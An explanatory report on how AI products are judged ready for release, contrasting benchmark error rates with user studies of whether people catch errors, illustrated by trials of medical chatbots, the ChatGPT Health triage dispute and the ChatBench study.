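# Release criteria for AI products: benchmark scores and pre-launch tests of whether users notice errors

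## What benchmarks and user tests each measure before a release

The decision to release an AI product depends on whether the evidence shows that it is good enough for a stated use. That evidence usually consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the developer runs on the AI system without users. One basic result is the error rate, the share of outputs that contain an error of a stated kind. However, many products rely on a person to check the output, such as a radiologist who reads a scan that software has marked, or a programmer who reviews suggested code. For these products, the amount of harm also depends on how many errors that person catches, which a benchmark run does not measure.

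NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases the decision to deploy on risks, impacts, costs and benefits in the context of use. Following an industrial quality standard, it defines validation as objective evidence that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". The *Manage* section of the accompanying playbook, which covers managing risks, treats deciding whether to deploy as a separate step. Within a company, senior management usually makes that decision. An early draft of the framework called for executives to take ultimate responsibility for deployment decisions, and BSA, a software industry association, asked for wording that gave executives a role in the "go/no-go decision for high risk systems". Some products, including certain medical devices, also need a regulator's approval.

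A release criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a product must meet before its developer releases it, such as "no more than 3% of summaries contain a wrong dose." If a team sets the condition after seeing the results, it can choose a threshold that the product already passes. A criterion is blocking if failing it stops the launch. Developers also track many measures that cannot stop a launch.

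### From an error to a harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. If the software gives a low probability to a scan that does contain a bleed, the radiologist can still prevent harm. She first has to see the evidence, so the relevant images must be on her screen and she must look at them. She then has to recognise the bright patch as blood and the software's score as wrong. Finally, she has to act in time, for instance by overriding the score before a colleague sends the patient home. If any of these steps fails, the error reaches the patient.

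Gaube and colleagues describe how each point can fail. The evidence may be hidden, late or scattered across several systems, and a poor interface or inattention may keep a person from noticing evidence that is available. Her earlier experience and how serious she thinks a mistake would be affect how she interprets it. To act, she needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is still possible. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) singles out the period of live use because an operator can still step in then, before an output takes effect.

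The losses at each step compound. For example, if the radiologist sees the evidence for 90% of the errors, recognises 80% of those and acts in time on 90% of the ones she recognises, she stops about 65% of the errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though none of these hypothetical rates looks alarming on its own. The detection rate is this final figure, the share of erroneous outputs that users notice and correct or reject before acting on them. An error that the radiologist notices after the patient has left counts as undetected.

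### What each test covers

| | Error occurs | User sees it | User recognises it | User acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes, as a rate | No | No | No |
| Satisfaction rating | Only as the user's impression | No | No | No |
| Red-team exercise | Yes, as examples | No | No | No |
| User study with known errors | No, the investigators choose the errors | Partly, from logs or eye tracking | Yes | Yes, if the study copies real time pressure |

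Automated tests such as benchmarks offer scale and consistency from one model to the next, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A machine cannot easily score whether a tired clinician notices a wrong dose. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends benchmarks especially where time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that tests confined to the technology have systemic limits for studying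 the human factors of real use. A trial of medical chatbots with 1,298 members of the public directly tested how far a system's score on its own carries over to people using it.

Satisfaction ratings record users' opinions. In a pilot evaluation of chatbots, NIST (2025) asked people to rate an application on scales such as "inaccurate" to "accurate" and to say whether they trusted it. The questionnaire also asked whether the application had made the mistake being tested. One task was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot. For the one application whose results NIST printed, users' answers about spoilers gave a score of 0.0 on a ten-point risk scale, while annotators' reviews of the conversations gave 3.26 for violations of the application's rules. The two questions differ somewhat, because the annotators also counted harmless information that the application wrongly withheld,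 and the results cover only one application in a pilot. Still, users who do not know a series will have trouble recognizing spoilers, so their answers can miss errors.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as difficult or hostile users. NIST's red-teamers tried, among other things, to make a travel assistant confidently state falsehoods, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Red-teaming finds errors that a fixed set of questions would miss. It doesn't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the testers are trying to cause them, or how often users notice errors, because the testers know what to look for.

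To test whether users catch errors, investigators must give them outputs already known to be correct or incorrect and record what they do. One way is to put a deliberate mistake, called a planted error, in an output. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) compare this method to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In their example, a hidden instruction makes a language model attribute a heart sound to the wrong disorder, with a convincing explanation, to test whether a medical student objects. In medical imaging, user studies are usually reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without a product.

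A human uplift study measures whether people do a task better with the AI system than with another tool, such as an internet search. Errors that users miss lower the result, but the result alone does not show whether the system made few errors or users caught many.

Some user tests happen only after part of the public has the product. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others get the old one. A staged release goes to a small group first and expands only if stated conditions hold. Both methods record real behaviour, but they can't measure the share of errors that users notice unless someone independently establishes which outputs were wrong.

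### The undetected error rate

A benchmark and a user study supply the two halves of one figure:

undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In a hypothetical comparison of two products for the same job, product A makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and its users catch 20% of them. Product B makes errors in 5%, and its users catch 80%. In 1,000 outputs, A makes 20 errors, of which users catch 4 and miss 16, an undetected error rate of 1.6%. B makes 50 errors, of which users catch 40 and miss 10, a rate of 1.0%. A therefore has the better benchmark score, but B has the lower undetected error rate. A team whose blocking criterion is "at most 3% errors" would release only A, but it would release only B if the criterion were "at most 1.2% undetected errors".

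If users caught the same share of errors in both products, the benchmark would rank them correctly. Choosing between products on benchmark scores alone therefore assumes that the detection rates are equal, or close enough not to change the ranking. In the example, B stays ahead as long as its users catch more than 68% of its errors. A would match B if A's users caught half of its errors.

There is some reason to doubt that a more accurate product leaves fewer errors unnoticed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that as systems grow more capable, their errors become harder to spot because the outputs look more convincing. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, which checking a mostly correct system requires. Neither argument includes an estimate of the size of the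 effect. Users of a more accurate product could still miss far fewer errors, and only measuring this on the product in question can show whether they do.

The formula also counts every undetected error equally, whereas NIST defines risk by both the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. B's advantage disappears if the errors its users miss do, on average, more than 1.6 times as much damage as those that A's users miss. The formula has no term for whether the harm can be undone, so it does not distinguish a wrong word in a draft that someone will reread from a wrong dose already injected.

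The time people have to check each output is reflected only in the detection rate, and that rate holds only for the conditions of the study. People who catch 80% of errors with five minutes for each output may catch far fewer with thirty seconds. Hunter and colleagues list time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of fail-safes among the conditions that should make investigators less confident of preventing harm, even in their own drills.

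The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that users wrongly reject or change. If B's users do this to 10% of its correct outputs, then for every 1,000 outputs they discard or spoil 95 good ones while stopping 40 bad ones. In a hospital, some of those 95 would mean a needless scan or a delay. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm the 40 errors would have caused.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

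Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Underreliance is rejecting an AI output that is correct. Older research on automation called these misuse and disuse. One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. Overreliance can also occur without that bias, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the system because she had no time to read the chart.

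Hunter and colleagues prefer a narrower definition, under which a person overrelies only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A student who accepts a wrong diagnosis has not overrelied by this definition if they would have got it wrong anyway. The narrower definition is useful for deciding whom to train, but the broader one fits release decisions better because the wrong diagnosis reaches the patient whether or not the student would have done better alone.

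Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. The two often go together, but a clerk may rely on a program she distrusts because her employer requires it, and a person may accept a doubtful answer to save time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should. A release criterion such as "users rate their trust at 4 out of 5 or higher" could reward a product whose errors are persuasive.

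### Why a study must show correct and incorrect outputs

A study of whether users notice errors needs wrong outputs that people might accept, to measure overreliance, and correct outputs that they might reject, to measure underreliance. If the study shows only wrong outputs, a user who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% and cannot be distinguished from an excellent checker. A user who accepts everything looks equally good in a study that shows only correct outputs. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds in a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, who each judged eight claims with the help of an AI system whose advice was sometimes wrong. The drill that Hunter and colleagues describe is weaker here because a student passes by reporting every mistake. A student who reports everything would also pass, unless the investigators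 count complaints about correct answers.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory from psychology, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to raise an alarm. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the same theory in two online experiments on how well people check information that an AI system has extracted. The standard measure of how well people tell errors from correct outputs, d′, is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. Users who catch 80% of errors and reject 10% of correct outputs score about 2.1. Users who also catch 80% but reject 60% of correct outputs score about 0.6, which means they can barely tell good outputs from bad.

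Simpler measures, such as final accuracy and agreement with the AI, can mislead. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI system. Someone who accepts everything product B produces agrees with it 100% of the time and is right 95% of the time. Someone who corrects 80% of its errors but spoils 10% of its correct outputs is right only 89.5% of the time. The person who never checks is more accurate but lets through five times as many of B's errors. Reporting the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately shows this trade-off. The number of correct and incorrect outputs a study needs depends on the product and the threshold it has to meet.

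Test results also depend on whether participants answer before or after they see the AI system's answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments they answered first, so that the investigators could tell reliance on the system from mere agreement with it. But answering first is also a known way to reduce overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that had a positive effect. If a product shows its draft immediately, a study that has participants answer first will probably overstate how many errors the product's users catch.

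## Medical chatbots: high exam scores and a trial with 1,298 members of the public

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now get close to full marks on medical licensing exams. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults reported using AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. These people usually have no medical training and no clinician to check the answer.

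*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared the performance of three models on their own with that of members of the public using the same models. A control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers,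 then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The investigators merged these lists into one list of relevant conditions for each scenario. The investigators also added irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so that participants had to work out which facts mattered.

The investigators recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 responses per group.

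Participants answered two questions: which healthcare service they needed, and which medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The second answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. To test the models alone, the investigators gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

### Results with and without users

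| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

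On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who used a search engine, did significantly better than the chatbot users. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that they named one in no more than about 48% of cases.

Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot users and the control group in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of responses were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone also did less well on this question. Llama 3 alone chose the right action in 48.8% of cases, which was not significantly better than its users. The chatbots may still have made a small difference, since groups of 600 responses can be too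 small to detect a gap of a few percentage points.

All three products would have met a release criterion requiring the model to name a relevant condition in at least 90% of cases when tested alone, but none would have met one requiring users to name relevant conditions at least as often as people using their usual sources. Asking users for their opinion would not have revealed the problem, because after the task, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

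The scoring rule may explain part of the gap between models and people. One matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group answered under the same rule and still did better than the chatbot users.

### Where the correct answers were lost

The table shows that accuracy fell at two points. The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. Many participants whose chatbot had named a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer. At most about half of the conversations in which the model named a relevant condition led to a correct answer.

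To explain the first loss, the investigators read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ the location, severity or frequency of the pain, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. A doctor would normally ask about these things, because patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

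The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Two conversations about the severe headache show how hard it can be to separate a user's omission from a model's error. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second, correctly, to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue to bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency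 because the messages were very similar, but the missing detail could also explain it. A benchmark that always includes the word "suddenly" would reveal neither the user's omission nor the model's inconsistency.

### How well users sorted right suggestions from wrong ones

The trial provides indirect evidence on whether people notice errors. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Choosing from the suggestions at random would have given an expected share of about 34%, while reliably recognising the wrong ones would have brought it close to 100%. Participants therefore did little better than chance at telling the chatbot's correct suggestions from its wrong ones.

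These averages allow a rough estimate of detection and false alarm rates. If every condition participants listed came from the chatbot, they kept about 0.8 of 1.5 wrong suggestions and 0.5 of 0.75 correct ones per conversation. They therefore dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions (detections) and 32% of the correct ones (false alarms), which gives a d′ of about 0.3, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart. The estimate is crude because some participants will have added conditions of their own. Leaving a condition out is also weaker evidence than rejecting it, since a participant may have stopped after writing down one answer. Studies with planted errors avoid this problem.

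Some participants caught mistakes. When Llama 3 initially misinterpreted symptoms of kidney stones, one participant steered it back to a correct conclusion. Another appears to have deliberately withheld some symptoms to check whether the model's suggestions fitted them. Others relied on weaker signals. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The investigators did not count how often each behavior occurred, so the examples show only that untrained users can sometimes detect errors.

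### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether either of two benchmarks would have predicted the trial's results. They added these comparisons after registering the trial's plan, so the comparisons are more exploratory than the main results.

They first selected 236 questions about conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing questions. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with the results of participants who had used that model. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons and was largely uncorrelated with how participants did. The passing mark for humans on the exam is about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

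The lack of correlation is less certain than the size of the gap. Only 6 of the 236 questions concerned tinnitus and 10 concerned bleeding around the brain, so a single question could move a model's score on those topics by 10 to 17 percentage points. This noise weakens any correlation, but it cannot explain why the exam scores were so much higher nearly everywhere.

The investigators then replaced the participants with simulated users, a method developers favour because it is cheap and still produces a conversation. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. Across 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, much better than the human participants did on both questions.

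The simulated patients also varied much less in their choices than real participants, who differed widely even with the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

A simulation that overstated scores by a constant amount could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find difficult. To test this, the investigators fitted a line for each of the three models, relating simulated scores to human scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher. The slopes for choosing an action were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were essentially unrelated to the human ones. With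 only ten scenarios per model, the slopes are imprecise, but for naming conditions a slope of 1 is well outside the reported margins.

The prompt for the simulated patient may explain part of the failure. It instructed the model to describe the symptoms in the text in simple language and not to invent anything. A simulated patient that does this passes on the scenario fairly faithfully, whereas many real participants left out the details that mattered. A simulation that omitted and misremembered symptoms as people do might predict better, but its designers would first need data from real users.

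### Limits of the trial and evidence on newer models

The three models were current in 2024 and are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. The participants also acted out symptoms they had only read about, received £2.25 and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. A person in real pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people can often identify without help, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones. The control group had access to a free and reliable health website, and a chatbot might compare better in a country without such a website.

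Newer studies address parts of the question. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. One version let users lead the conversation about their symptoms. The other four interviewed them, using either standard questions from medical training or questions that the model chose. The investigators then checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one that the participant had received from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.

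This result supports the idea that missing information caused much of the first loss in Bean's trial, and it suggests a remedy. It is not evidence about the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the user believed afterwards. Neither their study nor *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) had a group without a chatbot. In the 2026 study, people used an assistant in the Google Health App to prepare for an appointment, and the three groups differed only in the instructions the assistant received.

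Tests without human users suggest that more recent models still often give advice before they have asked enough questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent short, misspelled messages to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One message came from a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply included home care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication, although the script later revealed diabetes and a missed insulin injection. When they were instructed to ask first, the models stopped giving early advice in all 12 conversations. The demonstration used only four scripts, but in the larger *CARE-BENCH* test of 11 models, only 33.5% of replies asked for more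 information when that was the right next step, even though the models had instructions to be brief, safe and focused on what the patient should do.

None of these studies compares the conclusions of people using a 2025 or 2026 model with those of people using their usual sources, the comparison Bean and colleagues made. A registered trial (NCT07250516, entry reproduced by Syfrah) is designed to do so by giving laypeople either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine and comparing their diagnoses and care decisions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care. These relied mainly on people's own reports of their views and chatbot use, and much less on what they did.

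### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its triage, or how well it judged urgency. They reported that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. No users took part in the test, and the dispute that followed is about how much such a test can show about what would happen to users.

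The investigators wrote two versions of each of 30 medical situations, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without, which made 60 cases. They varied every case in 16 ways, for example by adding a relative who played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. They prompted the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

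The headline figure represents 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions, according to the study's supplementary tables. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other 5. The investigators later tested four emergencies with more obvious signs, including stroke and bacterial meningitis, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or about 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails in real emergencies, because the investigators did not choose the cases to match how often each condition occurs.

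The chatbot also recommended unnecessary doctor visits in 64.8% of its responses to cases where the patient could safely stay at home.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals. A peer reviewer had already objected that the prompts were not representative of what a real patient would write, and had suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. In the published review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues confirmed that they had not tried other prompts. They argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete and less organised information than the cases did.

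In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format by giving the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They presented each case either in its original wording or as a patient might put it, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

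| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy across all 60 cases varied by only a few points, but the under-triage rate for emergencies was three times as high in the highest row as in the lowest. Every free-text answer scored as a failure advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scoring recorded this conditional plan as a single letter, C. When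 the models had to answer the same message with a letter, all of them chose D.

An earlier set of tests by the same group gave the opposite result. With their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed a similar increase, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. In the first version of their paper, which reported only these tests, the group concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. After testing the original cases, they withdrew that general claim and now conclude that the format can create failures or hide them.

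This critique is limited because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and reached the other models through programming interfaces. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that the same model can have different instructions, tools and safeguards in such an interface than in the consumer product. The test format also cannot fully explain the group's own results, because models given the same prompts answered differently. Across all 16 variations of the original prompts for the cases without measurements, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis.

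The disagreement is partly medical. The physician who checked the critique's results disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to hospital immediately, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues had based that label on clinical guidelines, and in the version with measurements they read the patient's blood gases as a sign of impending respiratory failure. Three physicians had rated their cases independently, with very high agreement. If the label is wrong, most of the 33 failures no longer count as failures, whichever format is used.

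### Why a test without users can err in both directions

In Bean's trial, the models performed much better when tested alone than with users. This doesn't show that every test without users is too optimistic, though Ramaswamy and colleagues assumed so when they called their error rates a lower bound. Patients leave out symptoms, but they can also answer questions, follow a conditional plan or go to hospital despite reassuring advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that in 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The safety of such an answer depends on the patient reading to the end, doing the check and understanding the result.

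Suppose a chatbot recommends emergency care in 80% of emergencies. If 60% of the people who receive that advice follow it, and 10% of those who don't receive it go to hospital anyway, only 50% of patients get there (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). If those rates are 95% and 60%, 88% of patients get there. The share of patients who reach hospital can therefore be lower or higher than the chatbot's score, depending on what users do.

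Neither study of ChatGPT Health measured these rates. To measure them, investigators could give people the asthma case, let them talk to the actual product and record where they decide to go for care, then compare them with a group that uses its normal sources. The test would also need cases that are safe to manage at home, because the product recommended a doctor in many of those too. The ChatBench experiment made a similar comparison outside medicine by repeating benchmark questions with real users.

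## Benchmark questions and coding tasks repeated with real users

Bean's trial covered medical advice from chatbots. A developer of some other product could accept its results and still argue that benchmark scores are enough to decide on a release. The argument has three premises:

1. The errors that a system makes on the benchmark are the errors it will make in use.
2. A system that makes fewer errors does less harm, whatever its users do.
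3. A test with users would not change the decision.

There are some arguments for relying on benchmarks. A developer can build one from tasks that customers actually bring, and a system that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for users to overlook. A user study with a few hundred participants is slow and expensive, and it is often too small to tell two good products apart.

### When the error rate alone settles the matter

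The argument is right in one case, when the system's error rate in use is within the limit for undetected errors, because the undetected error rate can't be higher than the total error rate. If a team tolerates undetected errors in 1% of outputs and the system makes errors in 0.8% of its outputs in use, the product meets the criterion even if users catch none of them. A user study could only show that the undetected error rate is below 0.8%.

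The 0.8% has to be the error rate in use, however, and a benchmark estimates that rate only if its tasks and wording resemble those of real users. The benchmark also has to be large enough, because a system that makes no errors on 300 tasks could still have a true error rate of about 1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. To support a limit of 0.1%, the system would have to complete about 3,000 tasks without an error. The false alarm rate would still need a separate limit.

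### ChatBench: 396 exam questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested whether a benchmark predicts what people achieve with a chatbot by giving the same questions to models alone and to people using those models. The 396 questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and covered three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral reasoning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

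In the AI-alone condition, each model answered every question 50 times. Chang and colleagues ran this condition in several formats. In the letter-only format, which many public leaderboards use, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it received the question and answer options without further instructions, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer from its reply.

In the user-alone condition, people answered without help. In the user-with-AI condition, they had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering but could ask it anything. Some went directly to the chatbot, while others first answered the same question on their own. The website prevented participants from copying the question text, so they had to put the question in their own words, as someone with their own question would.

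The published set of 7,336 conversations includes conversations from two pilot studies, but the accuracies below come only from the main study. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people for the main study through Prolific and paid them $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

| Model and subject | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | User alone | User with AI, directly | User with AI, after answering alone |
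|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral reasoning | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama, high school maths | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
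| Llama, college maths | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama, physics | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% | 73% |
| Llama, moral reasoning | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% | 74% |

When the model first saw five example questions and could answer only with a letter, its scores differed from the users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 10 points when it answered in free text. Part of the apparent gap between benchmarks and use therefore came from a letter-only format that no user would impose.

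The remaining gap casts doubt on the premise that benchmark errors match errors in real use. People using GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 8% to 10% of the elementary maths questions and 16% of the physics questions, while GPT-4o alone got 1% and 3% wrong. A team that tolerated 5% wrong answers might conclude from the model's scores alone that it had no need to test users.

Most of these additional mistakes arose in the conversation. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 cases in which GPT-4o alone had answered a question correctly all 50 times but the user ended up with a wrong answer. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a maths problem needed. Only 34% of all conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which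 the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. GPT-4o classified the conversations for this part of the analysis, so the percentages depend partly on its judgment.

Conversations also corrected errors. With Llama, users did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model alone nearly always got wrong but a user answered correctly after talking with it. In almost half of these conversations the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the user asked. In the others the user chose correctly without getting the answer from the model, although with four options some of those choices will have been lucky guesses. Multiple-choice questions also make some mistakes easy to notice, because users know something is wrong when the chatbot gives a number that is not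 among the options.

The benchmark ranked the models correctly. GPT-4o's users outperformed Llama's in all five subjects when they went directly to the chatbot. However, GPT-4o's average lead fell from 25 points in the free-text test to 9 points with these users, and to 5 points when users answered alone first. Chang and colleagues note that a narrower lead could affect which model a company deploys, since a small model that runs on the user's own device may be preferable if it is only slightly worse.

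The free-text score was a poor guide to users' accuracy on individual questions, with a correlation of about 0.45. If users had really been as accurate as the model on each question, random variation would have lowered the correlation from 1 to only about 0.9.

### A simulator trained on real conversations

Chang and colleagues also tried to replace the users with a model. Their simulated user, based on GPT-4o, received an exam question, wrote an opening message to the chatbot, and then either asked something else or submitted an answer. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the real conversations about 237 of the questions, then compared its accuracy with that of real users on the other 159.

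| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only benchmark | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
| Free-text benchmark | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

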